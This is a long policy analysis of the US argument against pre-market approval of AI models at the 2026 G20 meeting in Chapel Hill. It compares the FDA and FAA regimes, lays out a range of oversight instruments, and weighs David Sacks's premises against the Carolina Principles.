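# The US case against an "FDA for AI" at the 2026 G20 meeting in Chapel Hill

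## What approval before release means, and how it differs from licensing and testing

On 1 September 2026, at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the United States warned other countries against requiring official approval before the release of artificial intelligence (AI) models. David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar" who now advises President Trump from outside the government, said an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster, the news agency IANS reported. He was referring to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls aircraft. He said governments could still consider transparency rules, disclosures and audits.

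Pre-market approval, or pre-approval, is a rule that a product may not be released until a public authority has judged it acceptable. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes applying such a rule to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), adds that the judgment must rest on experiments on the product itself and that the rule may cover development as well as sale. Several similar arrangements, including licences for developers and government tests of models, are often called an "FDA for AI" too. They differ mainly in who can refuse permission and what they can refuse it for.

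### How the FDA approves a new medicine

Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bans anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. The approval procedure is long, and the company does most of the work. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency's drug centre judges the evidence that companies send it and does not test the drugs itself.

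A company with a promising compound first tests it for toxicity in several animal species. It then files an Investigational New Drug application, which describes the drug's composition, its manufacture and a plan for testing it on people. FDA staff check that the trials would not expose volunteers to unreasonable risk and that volunteers will give informed consent. The company may begin the trials without written approval 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", a written order that stops the trial and gives the reason.

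The FDA's *Drug Approval Process* gives typical numbers for the three phases of human trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 80 healthy volunteers to learn its most frequent side effects and how the body breaks it down. In phase 2, they give it to hundreds of patients with the disease, often comparing them with similar patients on a placebo or another drug, for early evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and tests the drug on 300 to 3,000 patients, at different doses, in different populations and in combination with other drugs. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move from phase 1 to phase 2, and about 33% of those in phase 2 move to phase 3, so fewer than one in four drugs that enter human trials reach phase 3.

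The company then files a New Drug Application, which includes all the animal and human data and describes how the drug is made. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then review the data, and the agency also examines the proposed label and inspects the factory. It then approves the drug or sends the company a letter withholding approval. The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide unless both sides agree to more, but if the agency misses the deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug, because the ban holds until an approval takes effect. A company facing refusal can demand a hearing and afterwards appeal to a federal court.

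Safety monitoring continues after a drug is approved, because trials of a few thousand people can miss rare harms. The manufacturer must submit periodic safety reports, and doctors can report bad reactions. A new risk usually leads to a new warning on the label. In rare cases the drug comes off the market, and if there is an imminent hazard to public health, the government can suspend an approval immediately and hold the hearing later.

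The company bears the burden of proof throughout. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show it is unsafe, if they fail to show it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. Under most product law, by contrast, the state must establish some harm or defect before it can act.

All drugs can do harm, so the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) defines showing that a drug is safe as showing that its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients and uses named on its label. Reviewers tolerate more danger in a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment than in a preventive medicine for healthy people. They also accept some uncertainty when they decide. "Effective" means that "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies shows the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The agency generally expected two such trials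 until Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, made one main trial plus supporting evidence the usual requirement. A revised draft of the agency's guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, explains how companies can meet the standard that way.

The regime was not always so strict. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug without testing it for toxicity. The solvent was a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, most of them children. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before sale, but the FDA had only 60 days to object. Congress tightened the law again in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.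 According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), the old act allowed the FDA to stop an application from taking effect, while the law since 1962 has directed it to refuse any drug without substantial evidence that it works. Both versions count as pre-market approval, but they differ a good deal in what happens when the regulator is unsure or does nothing.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft type

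The FAA also has a veto, but it decides whether an aircraft design meets the rules set for it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer begins by briefing the agency on the proposed aircraft and applying for a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules that this particular design must meet. If the design has features that existing rules do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions for them or accept another measure that gives equivalent safety.

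In the third phase, the manufacturer drafts plans for showing compliance with each regulation through tests, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. The agency audits the factory. Ground and flight tests, the most rigorous part of the process, follow. FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flights. If the design meets every requirement in the certification basis, the agency issues the type certificate. It issues the production certificate after a final review of the manufacturer's quality controls.

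The FAA approves an aircraft if it meets technical standards, without having to decide whether the world is better off with it. A drug decision rests mainly on whether patients would be better off. The FAA also delegates more than the FDA. Since the 1920s, it has authorised qualified people inside manufacturers to do some checks and issue some certificates on its behalf. The FAA insists that this is not self-certification, and in September 2022 it began requiring those manufacturers to report and investigate any interference with the employees who do this work. Certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing one typically takes three to five.

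An AI regulator that worked like the FAA would need a list of requirements that a model either meets or fails, while one that worked like the FDA would have to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. *Certified Safe* builds mainly on the FAA's approach.

### Where the comparison with AI began

The FDA comparison predates today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt (2017) proposed that certain classes of algorithm should not go on sale until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Tutt, then a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, gave the examples of self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and software that screens job applicants. He argued that machine-learning systems resemble complex drugs because outsiders cannot easily judge them, their failures are hard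 to predict or trace to a cause, and some of those failures could kill. He also argued that lawsuits after the event would come too slowly. Part of his reasoning came from Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who had proposed an FDA for financial products in 2013.

Tutt's proposal was narrower than its title suggested. He sorted algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and would have left the vast majority alone. He saw approval as the strictest of several powers, which ranged upward from voluntary standards and disclosure. The standards he imagined were measurable. For instance, a self-driving system might have to show with 95% confidence that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure taken from human driving in 2012.

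General-purpose models fit the drug analogy poorly here. A drug has a known formula and a label stating its use. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), which favours mandatory review, concedes that a model's behaviour depends on how people fine-tune it (train it further for a purpose), how users prompt it and what other systems it connects to, and that tests for many harms are immature. It makes an exception for cyberattack, where a model either exploits a given software flaw or does not. The exception is reasonable, but such a test measures only ability, and someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

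By the time Sacks spoke, people were using "FDA for AI" to describe proposals well beyond Tutt's. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* traces some of the calls for an FDA for AI. Opponents use the phrase too, but the more careful ones distinguish between the proposals. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, for example, lists audits, impact statements, product labels and wider liability separately from licensing and pre-market approval.

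### Six instruments, from weakest to strongest

The table orders the main instruments by how much control over a model's release each takes away from the developer. The order is rough. For example, a compulsory audit binds a developer more than a voluntary test does.

| Instrument | Who decides on release | When | On what evidence | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Before or after release, as the law sets | The developer's own account of the model, its tests and its faults | A developer that refuses to publish may face a fine; the release stands |
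| Independent audit | The developer; the auditor gives an opinion | Before release or at intervals | Records, practices and sometimes the model, as an outsider finds them | An auditor may refuse a clean report; the developer may still release |
| Voluntary testing | The developer | Before release, if the developer agrees | An outside body's tests of the model | The developer may refuse the test, or ignore its result, without penalty |
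| Required testing without a veto | The developer, after the test | Before release | Test results on the model | Refusing the test is unlawful; a bad result does not stop release |
| Licensing of developers | An authority admits the firm; the firm then decides on each model | Before the activity starts, and at renewal | The firm's competence, security and past conduct | A firm without a licence may not do the work at all |
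| Approval of each model | The authority | Before each release | Evidence about that model, against a legal standard | The model stays off the market unless new evidence or an appeal changes the decision |

Tutt, borrowing a scale from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, classifies disclosures by how detailed they are, who gets to see them and how soon. They range from a summary that a few outside experts may read after some years to full and immediate publication. Neither gives anyone the power to stop a release, although a developer that must publish an embarrassing test result may well decide to delay the release.

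In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's account. The audit's value depends on what the auditor may examine and who pays. The AI Now Institute warns of "check-box certification", in which firms collect certificates while existing enforcement weakens. Its warning is about FDA-style oversight, so instruments stronger than audits can have the same problem.

Testing examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does this by agreement with developers. The US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security objects that voluntary schemes cannot bind developers who don't want to be bound. A legal duty to undergo testing only partly answers that objection, because a reckless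 developer would have to learn what its model can do but could still release it. The state would learn this too, and could use the results to warn hospitals or banks, or as evidence in a later lawsuit.

A licence applies to a firm, while product approval requires a separate decision on each new release. Sacks compared an AI approval agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), where Americans queue for driving licences. But the long line of models he described fits product approval better than licensing, since a licensed driver can make any number of journeys without asking again. The FAA uses both kinds of control, issuing type certificates for designs and production certificates for manufacturers that can build those designs reliably.

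Approval can also be limited to certain uses. Tutt's agency could have approved a driving algorithm for motorway use only, as the FDA approves a drug for stated conditions.

### Three borderline cases

Real schemes mix these features, and their names are a poor guide. Three invented cases show where the lines run.

Suppose a law requires developers to give each frontier model to a government laboratory 30 days before release. The laboratory finds that one model can break into hospital computers and publishes the finding, but the developer can still lawfully release the model on day 31. This is required testing rather than approval, because no official had the power to judge the model unacceptable. Small changes in drafting could alter that. If the law forbids release until the laboratory has finished and sets no time limit, a slow laboratory can hold a model back for a year without refusing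 it, and developers will face a queue even though the law gives no one a veto. If the laboratory may object within the 30 days, and the developer may release the model if it doesn't, the scheme has become approval of roughly the 1938 kind.

In the second case, any firm that wants to train models above a certain size needs a licence. To get one, it must show that it can protect its models from theft and that it employs competent safety staff. A firm obtains the licence and releases eight models in a year without telling the regulator about any of them beforehand. The firm had official permission in advance, but nobody reviewed its products. The burden also falls differently, because a newcomer must qualify before it has anything to sell, while an established company qualifies only once. If the licence required the regulator's written consent for each model, it would become model-by-model approval,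 whatever the statute called it. A power to revoke the licence after a harmful release would not have that effect, though a firm worried about losing it might start asking for informal clearance.

In the third and hardest case, a government invites developers to submit their models for a review that it describes as voluntary. One firm declines, and within a month it loses its public contracts and the export permits it needs to serve customers abroad. Whether the review was voluntary depends on how much declining harms the firm. A firm can withstand losing a seat on an advisory panel, but perhaps not losing its foreign market. If the government punishes firms only for declining, and those that take part may release their models whatever the reviewers find, the scheme amounts to required testing without a veto. If it also punishes firms for releasing a model over the reviewers' objection, the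 reviewers are in practice approving models. The firm may then have fewer protections than a drug company. The statute gives a drug company a standard, a timetable, a right to a hearing and a right to appeal in court, but a government that denies having a veto has little reason to provide any of these.

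## The argument made at Chapel Hill, step by step

The Group of 20 (G20) consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for most of the world's economic output. The United States held its rotating presidency in 2026 and planned a series of meetings in American cities, including one on innovation in Chapel Hill, before the leaders' summit in Florida in December. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) invited reporters to the Carolina Inn, a hotel on the University of North Carolina's campus, for two days of speeches and "fireside chats" in front of commerce and technology ministers.

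The Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the meeting together. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has regulatory power over AI because his department controls exports of advanced technology and includes CAISI, the centre that tests models. Michael Kratsios directs the White House office, which has no comparable powers. According to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Kratsios led the first day, when he spoke by video with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Lutnick led the second day, and his guests were Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), Lutnick said he wanted only people who would come in person.

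China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, and representatives of Germany, France and Italy also attended. Reuters reporters Rozen and Whittington saw a handful of protesters outside on the first day. By the second morning, according to Fortune (2026), there were hundreds protesting against AI, data centres and the billionaires behind both.

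### Sacks's five premises

David Sacks addressed the ministers on the first day, also by video. He had been the White House's AI and crypto czar, a temporary job limited to 130 days of service. On 26 March 2026, Reuters reported that he was stepping down and joining the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts that makes recommendations. He co-chairs it with Kratsios, and The Daily Signal named Zuckerberg and Huang among its members, so at least four of the Chapel Hill speakers belong to the council. Sacks was therefore speaking as an outside adviser, but he said what "we" would oppose, and IANS reported his speech as the US position.

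IANS also published the fullest account of what he said. Put in order, his case has five premises.

1. Approval takes years, while AI companies bring out new models every two months. Sacks called AI "too dynamic and fast-moving" for that.
2. A new agency that has to approve AI releases will become a queue. This was his "DMV for AI".
3. The founders of new companies could not get through it. Young people started Meta and Google in modest settings, and each company is now worth more than $1 trillion. Sacks doubted that those founders could have found their way through the bureaucracy if they had needed Washington's approval for their products.
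4. Existing laws already cover the harms that AI can do. He listed fraud, discrimination, privacy violations, defective products, copyright infringement and non-consensual imagery. Governments that want to do more should build on those laws and on the agencies they already have.
5. Governments can regulate a product later, once it has succeeded and people understand its effects better.

He concluded that governments should not make AI models wait for official approval.

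If a developer finished a model every two months and each approval took five years, the FAA's minimum for a new aircraft type, the developer would have built 30 newer models by the time the first one went on sale. This illustration of the speed premise assumes that reviewing a model takes about as long as reviewing an aircraft, and IANS quotes no separate argument for that.

The queue premise would matter even if reviews were short. An agency that needs only three weeks per model can build up a backlog if models arrive faster than its staff can review them. So a promise of quick reviews would address the speed premise but not the queue premise, unless it came with enough reviewers or a deadline after which the developer could go ahead.

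Delays, queues and discouraged founders are all drawbacks of approval. They can't settle the matter alone, since drug approval is also slow and expensive and few people want to abolish it. They seem pointless if, as claimed, existing law and later regulation can do the same job. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth and fifth premises, although people remember the speed comparison and the DMV.

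Those two premises depend on a judgment that Sacks left unstated, at least in the published accounts. A reviewer can mistakenly release a harmful product or hold back a good one. Regulating later means accepting some harmful releases to avoid delaying good products, which is sensible if a court or an agency can remedy most of the harm afterwards. Someone who thinks a single release could do enormous and permanent damage will reject that tradeoff, even if everything said about the DMV is true.

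Sacks also described how much investment he thought governments would be putting at risk. He said companies were investing about $800 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 and would invest $1.4 trillion in 2027. He compared this build-out to that of the railways in the nineteenth century.

### What he left open

Sacks still saw a role for government in AI. He suggested transparency rules, disclosures and audits, as well as antitrust law if technology markets turned into monopolies or duopolies.

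He could presumably tolerate disclosure and audit because neither takes the release decision away from the developer. IANS reports nothing from him on testing or on licences for firms. His premise about speed counts against a compulsory test if the developer has to wait for the result, but barely does if the test runs alongside the developer's own launch preparations. A licence for the firm would not delay individual models, but it would still be an obstacle for two founders in a garage.

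### Where the argument came from

Sacks had been making a version of this case for about three years. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks forecasts from the podcast he co-hosts, records a remark that appears to date from 2023. He said that racing to create "a new FDA" would destroy American innovation in AI, and that other countries would not slow down. The remark covers innovation and foreign rivals, but not queues or existing law. The website rates the forecast as inconclusive because the United States never created the agency.

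He stated the rivalry premise most clearly on 8 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), he said that the American lead was six to nine months and that every month counted, so an FDA for AI could make the US lose the race. This would add a sixth premise, that delay would hand the lead to China.

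The published accounts of his Chapel Hill speech do not include this premise, possibly because of the audience. A Chinese minister was attending, and the United States wanted his government's agreement. The premise is also awkward to present to 20 delegations, because it gives one country a reason not to hold itself back while its rivals carry on, but gives all of them much less reason to reject an approval requirement together.

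In the same June interview, Sacks conceded that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was "at the level of a cyber weapon". He complained of a "moral panic" about AI, but said he was open to evidence and that the government should act if there was a real problem. He objects to approval but not to all legislation, and he wanted Congress to agree on one national rulebook in place of differing state laws.

By August Sacks was using the DMV comparison against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied that the company tries hard to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below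 some level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

The charge of regulatory capture is a harsher version of the premise about founders. At Chapel Hill, Sacks said that newcomers would get lost in the process, and in August he said that an established company wanted that to happen. The milder claim can be true even if everyone who proposes approval means well. Both claims assume that the rule would apply to small firms, which Amodei's exemptions are meant to address.

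At Chapel Hill, Sacks credited Silicon Valley's success to "permissionless innovation". Internet engineers, including Vint Cerf, had already used the phrase to describe a network on which anyone could start a service without asking the people who ran the cables. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made it the title of a book in 2014. He argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they come up, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm to society. Sacks's version, as IANS reported it, was simply that entrepreneurs could develop products without first going to Washington. People who want frontier models to require approval generally believe they have the compelling case that Thierer's exception calls for.

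Sacks shifted his emphasis again soon after the meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about slowing down at the frontier, and he told them to go ahead on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that market pressure and product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective goods, already discipline the companies. He told them to stop demanding an approval process that "supersedes product liability". At Chapel Hill, product liability had been one item in a list of six. By 13 September it was his main alternative to approval, and he had added the objection that approval would displace lawsuits. If it did, an approved developer might be better protected from suits by injured customers than an unapproved one. The next day, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he again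 described the fears about AI as a panic.

### No approval, no new regulator, no new rules

Many news reports summed up the American message as "hands-off". That covers three different claims, and different people made them.

Sacks argued that governments should not require approval of models. The argument against creating a new regulator came first from an unnamed White House official. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that the official told Reuters the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development. Sacks agreed. He told the ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI, and Axios reported that he opposed any new regulatory body for it. The administration was still debating whether to create a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

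Nobody quite made the third claim, that governments should write no new rules. Rozen and Whittington's story opens with the United States urging countries to avoid creating rules for AI, but Kratsios's own words were milder. He said that countries that signed the Carolina Principles would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" and should not treat every emerging technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". At the closing press conference he gave an example of new rules that he thought necessary, and it came from one of the two industries that Sacks was using as a warning. IANS (2026) reported him as saying that commercial drones needed new regulation because existing aviation law was not designed for large-scale drone deliveries.

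A government could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Giving an existing ministry the power to veto models would create an approval requirement without a new regulator. A new office that only collected and published developers' test results would be a new regulator without the power to approve models. A law requiring developers to disclose accidents to an existing consumer agency would be a new rule that involved neither a new regulator nor an approval requirement. The premises also support the three claims to different degrees.

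| Premise | No approval of models | No new regulator | No new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes years; models appear every two months | Supports it | Relevant only if the regulator approves releases | Relevant only to rules that make developers wait |
| A new agency becomes a queue | Supports it | Relevant only if the regulator approves releases | Little bearing |
| Founders could not get through | Supports it, if the rule reaches small firms | Some support, as one more office to deal with | Some support, since any rule costs a small firm time |
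| Existing laws cover the harms | Supports it, if those laws work as well as review before release | Strong support | Strong support |
| Governments can regulate later | Supports it | Little bearing, since a new body could write the later rules | Supports waiting, but not a permanent ban on rules |
| Delay would hand the lead to China (June 2026) | Supports it | Relevant only if the regulator slows developers down | Relevant only to rules that slow developers down |

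The case against a new regulator rests mostly on existing law. Sacks's DMV comparison described an agency that "has to approve AI product releases". An office with no power over releases would not keep models waiting for approval, so its opponents have to argue that current agencies can do its work or that it would eventually gain the power to block releases.

Kratsios's position is harder to classify, because he set a condition and did not say how it applies to frontier models. If an AI model that can break into computer networks raises a novel consideration, as drone deliveries did, his principle permits a new rule for it and does not limit how strict that rule may be. A supporter of approval could therefore accept the principle. Supporters and opponents would then disagree about whether the danger is new and whether existing law can handle it, which brings the dispute back to Sacks's fourth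 premise.

### The other speakers

Musk made the broadest argument. Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do, and Axios' *EU tech chief* reports that he answered that new things must be "default legal as opposed to default illegal". He said things are generally default illegal in the European Union, which slows new technology down. Pre-market approval makes a product illegal until a regulator approves it, so Musk's principle, taken literally, would rule out such approval for all products, including medicines. Sacks's argument was narrower because it relied on what is peculiar to AI, above all its pace.

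In The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, Huang urged governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave theoretical harm alone. He also thought that companies, rather than officials, should be responsible for making their products safe. His distinction between actual and theoretical harm fits with regulating later, but it is stricter. Reviews before release, compulsory safety tests and duties to disclose dangerous abilities all deal with harm that has not happened yet. Sacks was willing to consider disclosure, but on a strict reading, Huang's rule would leave little room for it until somebody had been hurt.

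TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described the agreed principles themselves as favouring rules for demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, which is close to what Huang had told reporters.

Huang's second argument was about countries that buy AI rather than build it. He told the ministers that the worst outcome was to be left behind, and that fearful talk could bring it about. This probably mattered more to most governments in the room than the race with China, because they have no lead to lose. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports a similar appeal from Altman, who called adopting AI "non-negotiable" and compared it with electricity. He said that OpenAI wanted to set enough constraints on its systems to avoid catastrophic risks, but that countries would use the systems in different ways and the company would respect that.

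Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and run them. He had a commercial interest, since Meta was presenting itself as a leader in such models. Open-weight models also weaken the fifth premise. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, so regulators who wait have fewer options.

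Hassabis was the exception among the executives. Rozen and Whittington reported that he called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems, but they did not say who would run the tests or whether a model that failed could still go on sale. His proposal is compatible with Sacks's conclusion unless failing a test would block a model's sale, which is the arrangement Sacks called a disaster.

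Lutnick backed the American position in general terms. When Axios asked him whether the administration was moving towards tighter control of AI releases, imports and exports, he answered, "No, the opposite." He thought companies should be free to compete with their models if those had "reasonable" guardrails, but he did not say who would judge what was reasonable.

Some of the invited governments were less enthusiastic. Canada's delegation planned to ask for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". Virkkunen disputed the hosts' contrast between Europe and the United States. She told Axios that Americans often get similar safeguards through court cases, and that the EU was working on its own framework for testing models before release. Even so, Lutnick announced on 2 September that every G20 member had endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026).

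## What the Carolina Principles say about approval

The ministers at Chapel Hill adopted two texts on 2 September 2026. One is the Carolina Principles, a four-page document with 24 short clauses on research, commercialisation and adoption. The other is a longer statement (G20, 2026) that summarises the Principles and adds passages on public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The Principles cover "emerging technologies" in general and never mention artificial intelligence. They contain nothing on pre-market approval of products, and the word "approval" appears only once, in a clause about pilot projects.

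### Who agreed to them

IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that "we had all 20 countries agree". Only 19 of the G20's members are countries, and the United States had excluded one of them for the year. According to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in December 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa's government to the G20 during the US presidency of the group. South Africa had already responded to a similar statement from President Trump by saying that it was a member "in its own name and right".

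South Africa was therefore almost certainly absent from Chapel Hill. Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings* reports that three weeks after the meeting, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said he was disappointed that other members had not defended it. China did defend it at the end of October. Both texts were issued in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the British government attributed the G20 (2026) statement to ministers "who met in North Carolina". Without South Africa the group has 18 countries and two unions, so Lutnick's 20 may be a correct count of the members present, but it doesn't include every G20 country.

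### No clause against new regulators

The Carolina Principles do not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although a Bloomberg report in The Star and a TechRepublic headline said they do. In clause III.3, the ministers aim to work closely with regulators and to give them flexibility when existing rules "do not fit neatly". A government could set up a new AI agency without contradicting any of the 24 clauses.

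The reports match the aim that the unnamed White House official described to Reuters beforehand. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, Stan (2026) called the request shrewd, because a country without such a body has nobody to write the rules. Negotiators may have dropped the request, or American officials may never have put it in the draft.

Both texts call for each member to write its own policies on emerging technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over them, which is the closest they come to addressing approval. Opponents of an international AI authority can quote that sentence, but so can a country that wants a national regulator with a veto over models, since it leaves the decision to that country.

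The ministers did not adopt Huang's preference for rules about demonstrated harms either, although TechRepublic reported that they had. They wanted the route through regulation to be "evidence-based", but evidence can come from a laboratory test before anyone has been hurt. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported a call to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation, but the statement is milder. In it, the ministers say that "outdated or inflexible" approaches can unintentionally restrict innovation, and they praise policies that are "well-designed, proportionate, and adaptable". MeriTalk's description, "flexible, risk-based regulation" with the qualifier "where appropriate", was more accurate than most.

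### Where the American argument shows

The United States proposed the Principles, so some resemblance to its speakers' arguments is expected and doesn't show that Sacks's speech produced any of the clauses. Kratsios's prepared remarks, which Reuters saw before he delivered them and GDN Online summarized, already described what countries would be agreeing to. A draft therefore existed before Sacks spoke, and no published account traces a clause to him.

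Clause III.1 comes closest to his claim that existing laws cover the harms. The ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific rules to emerging technologies "where appropriate", because each sector's regulators know its risks and already have enforcement powers. A medicines agency would regulate AI that helps diagnose patients, and a banking supervisor would regulate AI that approves loans. The clause concerns how people use a technology, so it provides little guidance on a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

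Kratsios said that signatories would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". The ministers agreed in Clause III.2 of the final text to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to aim new rules at gaps rather than duplicate existing protections.

Kratsios's wording is stricter than the final clause in one way and looser in another. "Reserve" suggests that new rules should be rare, while "focus any new regulation" accepts that there may be some and is about where to direct them. But Kratsios's phrase sets only one condition, novelty, while the final clause also requires that existing law fall short. "Adequately" softens this second condition, because a government need only show that current law doesn't deal with a danger well enough, not that it is silent about it. The ministerial statement's summary of the clause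 leaves out "adequately", which makes the summary slightly stricter. These differences aren't evidence of how the negotiations went, since Kratsios may simply have been shortening a clause whose wording negotiators had already settled.

In clause III.6, the ministers aim to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they assess regulation, meaning the benefits people miss while they wait for a technology or go without it. This is the strongest sign in the Principles of the American complaint about slow approval. Considering this cost is sensible, and regulators often neglect it because people who would have gained from a delayed product rarely know it. But the ministers put the cost "among other factors" and did not say how much weight it should carry. They also added that adoption should be "trustworthy, secure, and timely", and the first two requirements can justify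 some delay.

Only Clause II.5 mentions approval. In it, the ministers support streamlining "permitting and approval processes" for pilot projects and demonstrations, such as a trial of delivery drones over a single town. They reason that supervised settings carry lower risk and so deserve consideration for a faster review. The ministers accept that approval processes exist and ask for speed where mistakes do the least damage. Releasing a frontier model to hundreds of millions of people is very different from running a supervised pilot.

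Sacks might have liked best a sentence outside the Principles, in the statement's passage on standards, where the ministers say that consumers, choosing in a free market, "will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can't choose a model that an official keeps off the market. But choosing the most suitable model is different from deciding whether a model is too dangerous for anyone to have. Patients and doctors, for example, choose among medicines that the FDA has approved.

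Two of his arguments have no counterpart in the Principles, which neither mention how quickly AI companies release new models nor advise governments to wait until a product has succeeded before regulating it. Clause III.5 provides for updating rules when "evolving technical capabilities or operational evidence" show that they no longer suit the technology. New evidence could lead a government to tighten its rules as easily as to relax them.

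### How much the wording commits anyone to

Bloomberg described the Principles as non-binding, and their wording supports this. The ministers "support" them, and each group of clauses begins with "We aim to". The Principles contain no deadline, no duty to report progress and no penalty. In the accompanying statement, the ministers aim only to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Principles, which leaves each government free to consider a principle and decide against it.

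The preamble adds that members should apply the Principles flexibly, given differences in their legal systems, their circumstances and the maturity of the technologies. It also mentions the need to build public trust. Both texts repeatedly refer to "secure" and "trustworthy" deployment. The ministers acknowledged but did not replace the G20's 2019 AI Principles, under which AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life.

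The preamble's call for governments to "draw lessons from how mature technologies evolved under prior policy frameworks" also fits poorly with an argument against approval. Medicines and passenger aircraft are mature technologies, and both grew into enormous industries under regulators that could block new products. The American hosts presumably had in mind the internet, or the railways that Sacks mentioned.

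Opponents of approval can still use the Principles. Stan notes that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. A company lobbying against an approval bill in Brasília or Jakarta can now quote clause III.6 and ask the ministry to estimate what would be lost through delay. A supporter of the bill can quote "secure and trustworthy" in return, but that phrase will probably be less persuasive because it is so common in such documents.

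### Would an approval law contradict the Principles?

Suppose a G20 country bans the release of any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power until the country's cybersecurity agency has tested whether the model can break into well-defended networks. The agency must publish its pass mark in advance and decide within 45 days, and a developer whose model fails can appeal to a court. Supporters and opponents of this rule could both use the text of the Carolina Principles to argue their case.

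| Passage | Against the law | For the law |
|---|---|---|
| III.1: existing sector rules, "where appropriate" | Banks, hospitals and power companies already have regulators that can control how they use AI | No sector regulator is responsible for a model that anyone can point at any sector |
| III.2: new rules for gaps | Breaking into computers is already a crime | Criminal law punishes the intruder and leaves the developer free to release the tool |
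| III.3: a clear and predictable route | Tests must change with each generation of models, so developers can't plan for them | A published pass mark, a deadline and an appeal are more predictable than most regulation |
| III.6: the cost of delay | For 45 days everyone with a good use for the model goes without it | The government only has to consider that cost, and the deadline caps it |
| II.5: faster approval of pilots | The ministers wanted approval processes to be shorter | They gave low risk as the reason, and general release is not low-risk |
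| Statement, on standards: consumers decide | Consumers can't choose a model that officials are holding back | The same passage relies on standards "alongside" competition |

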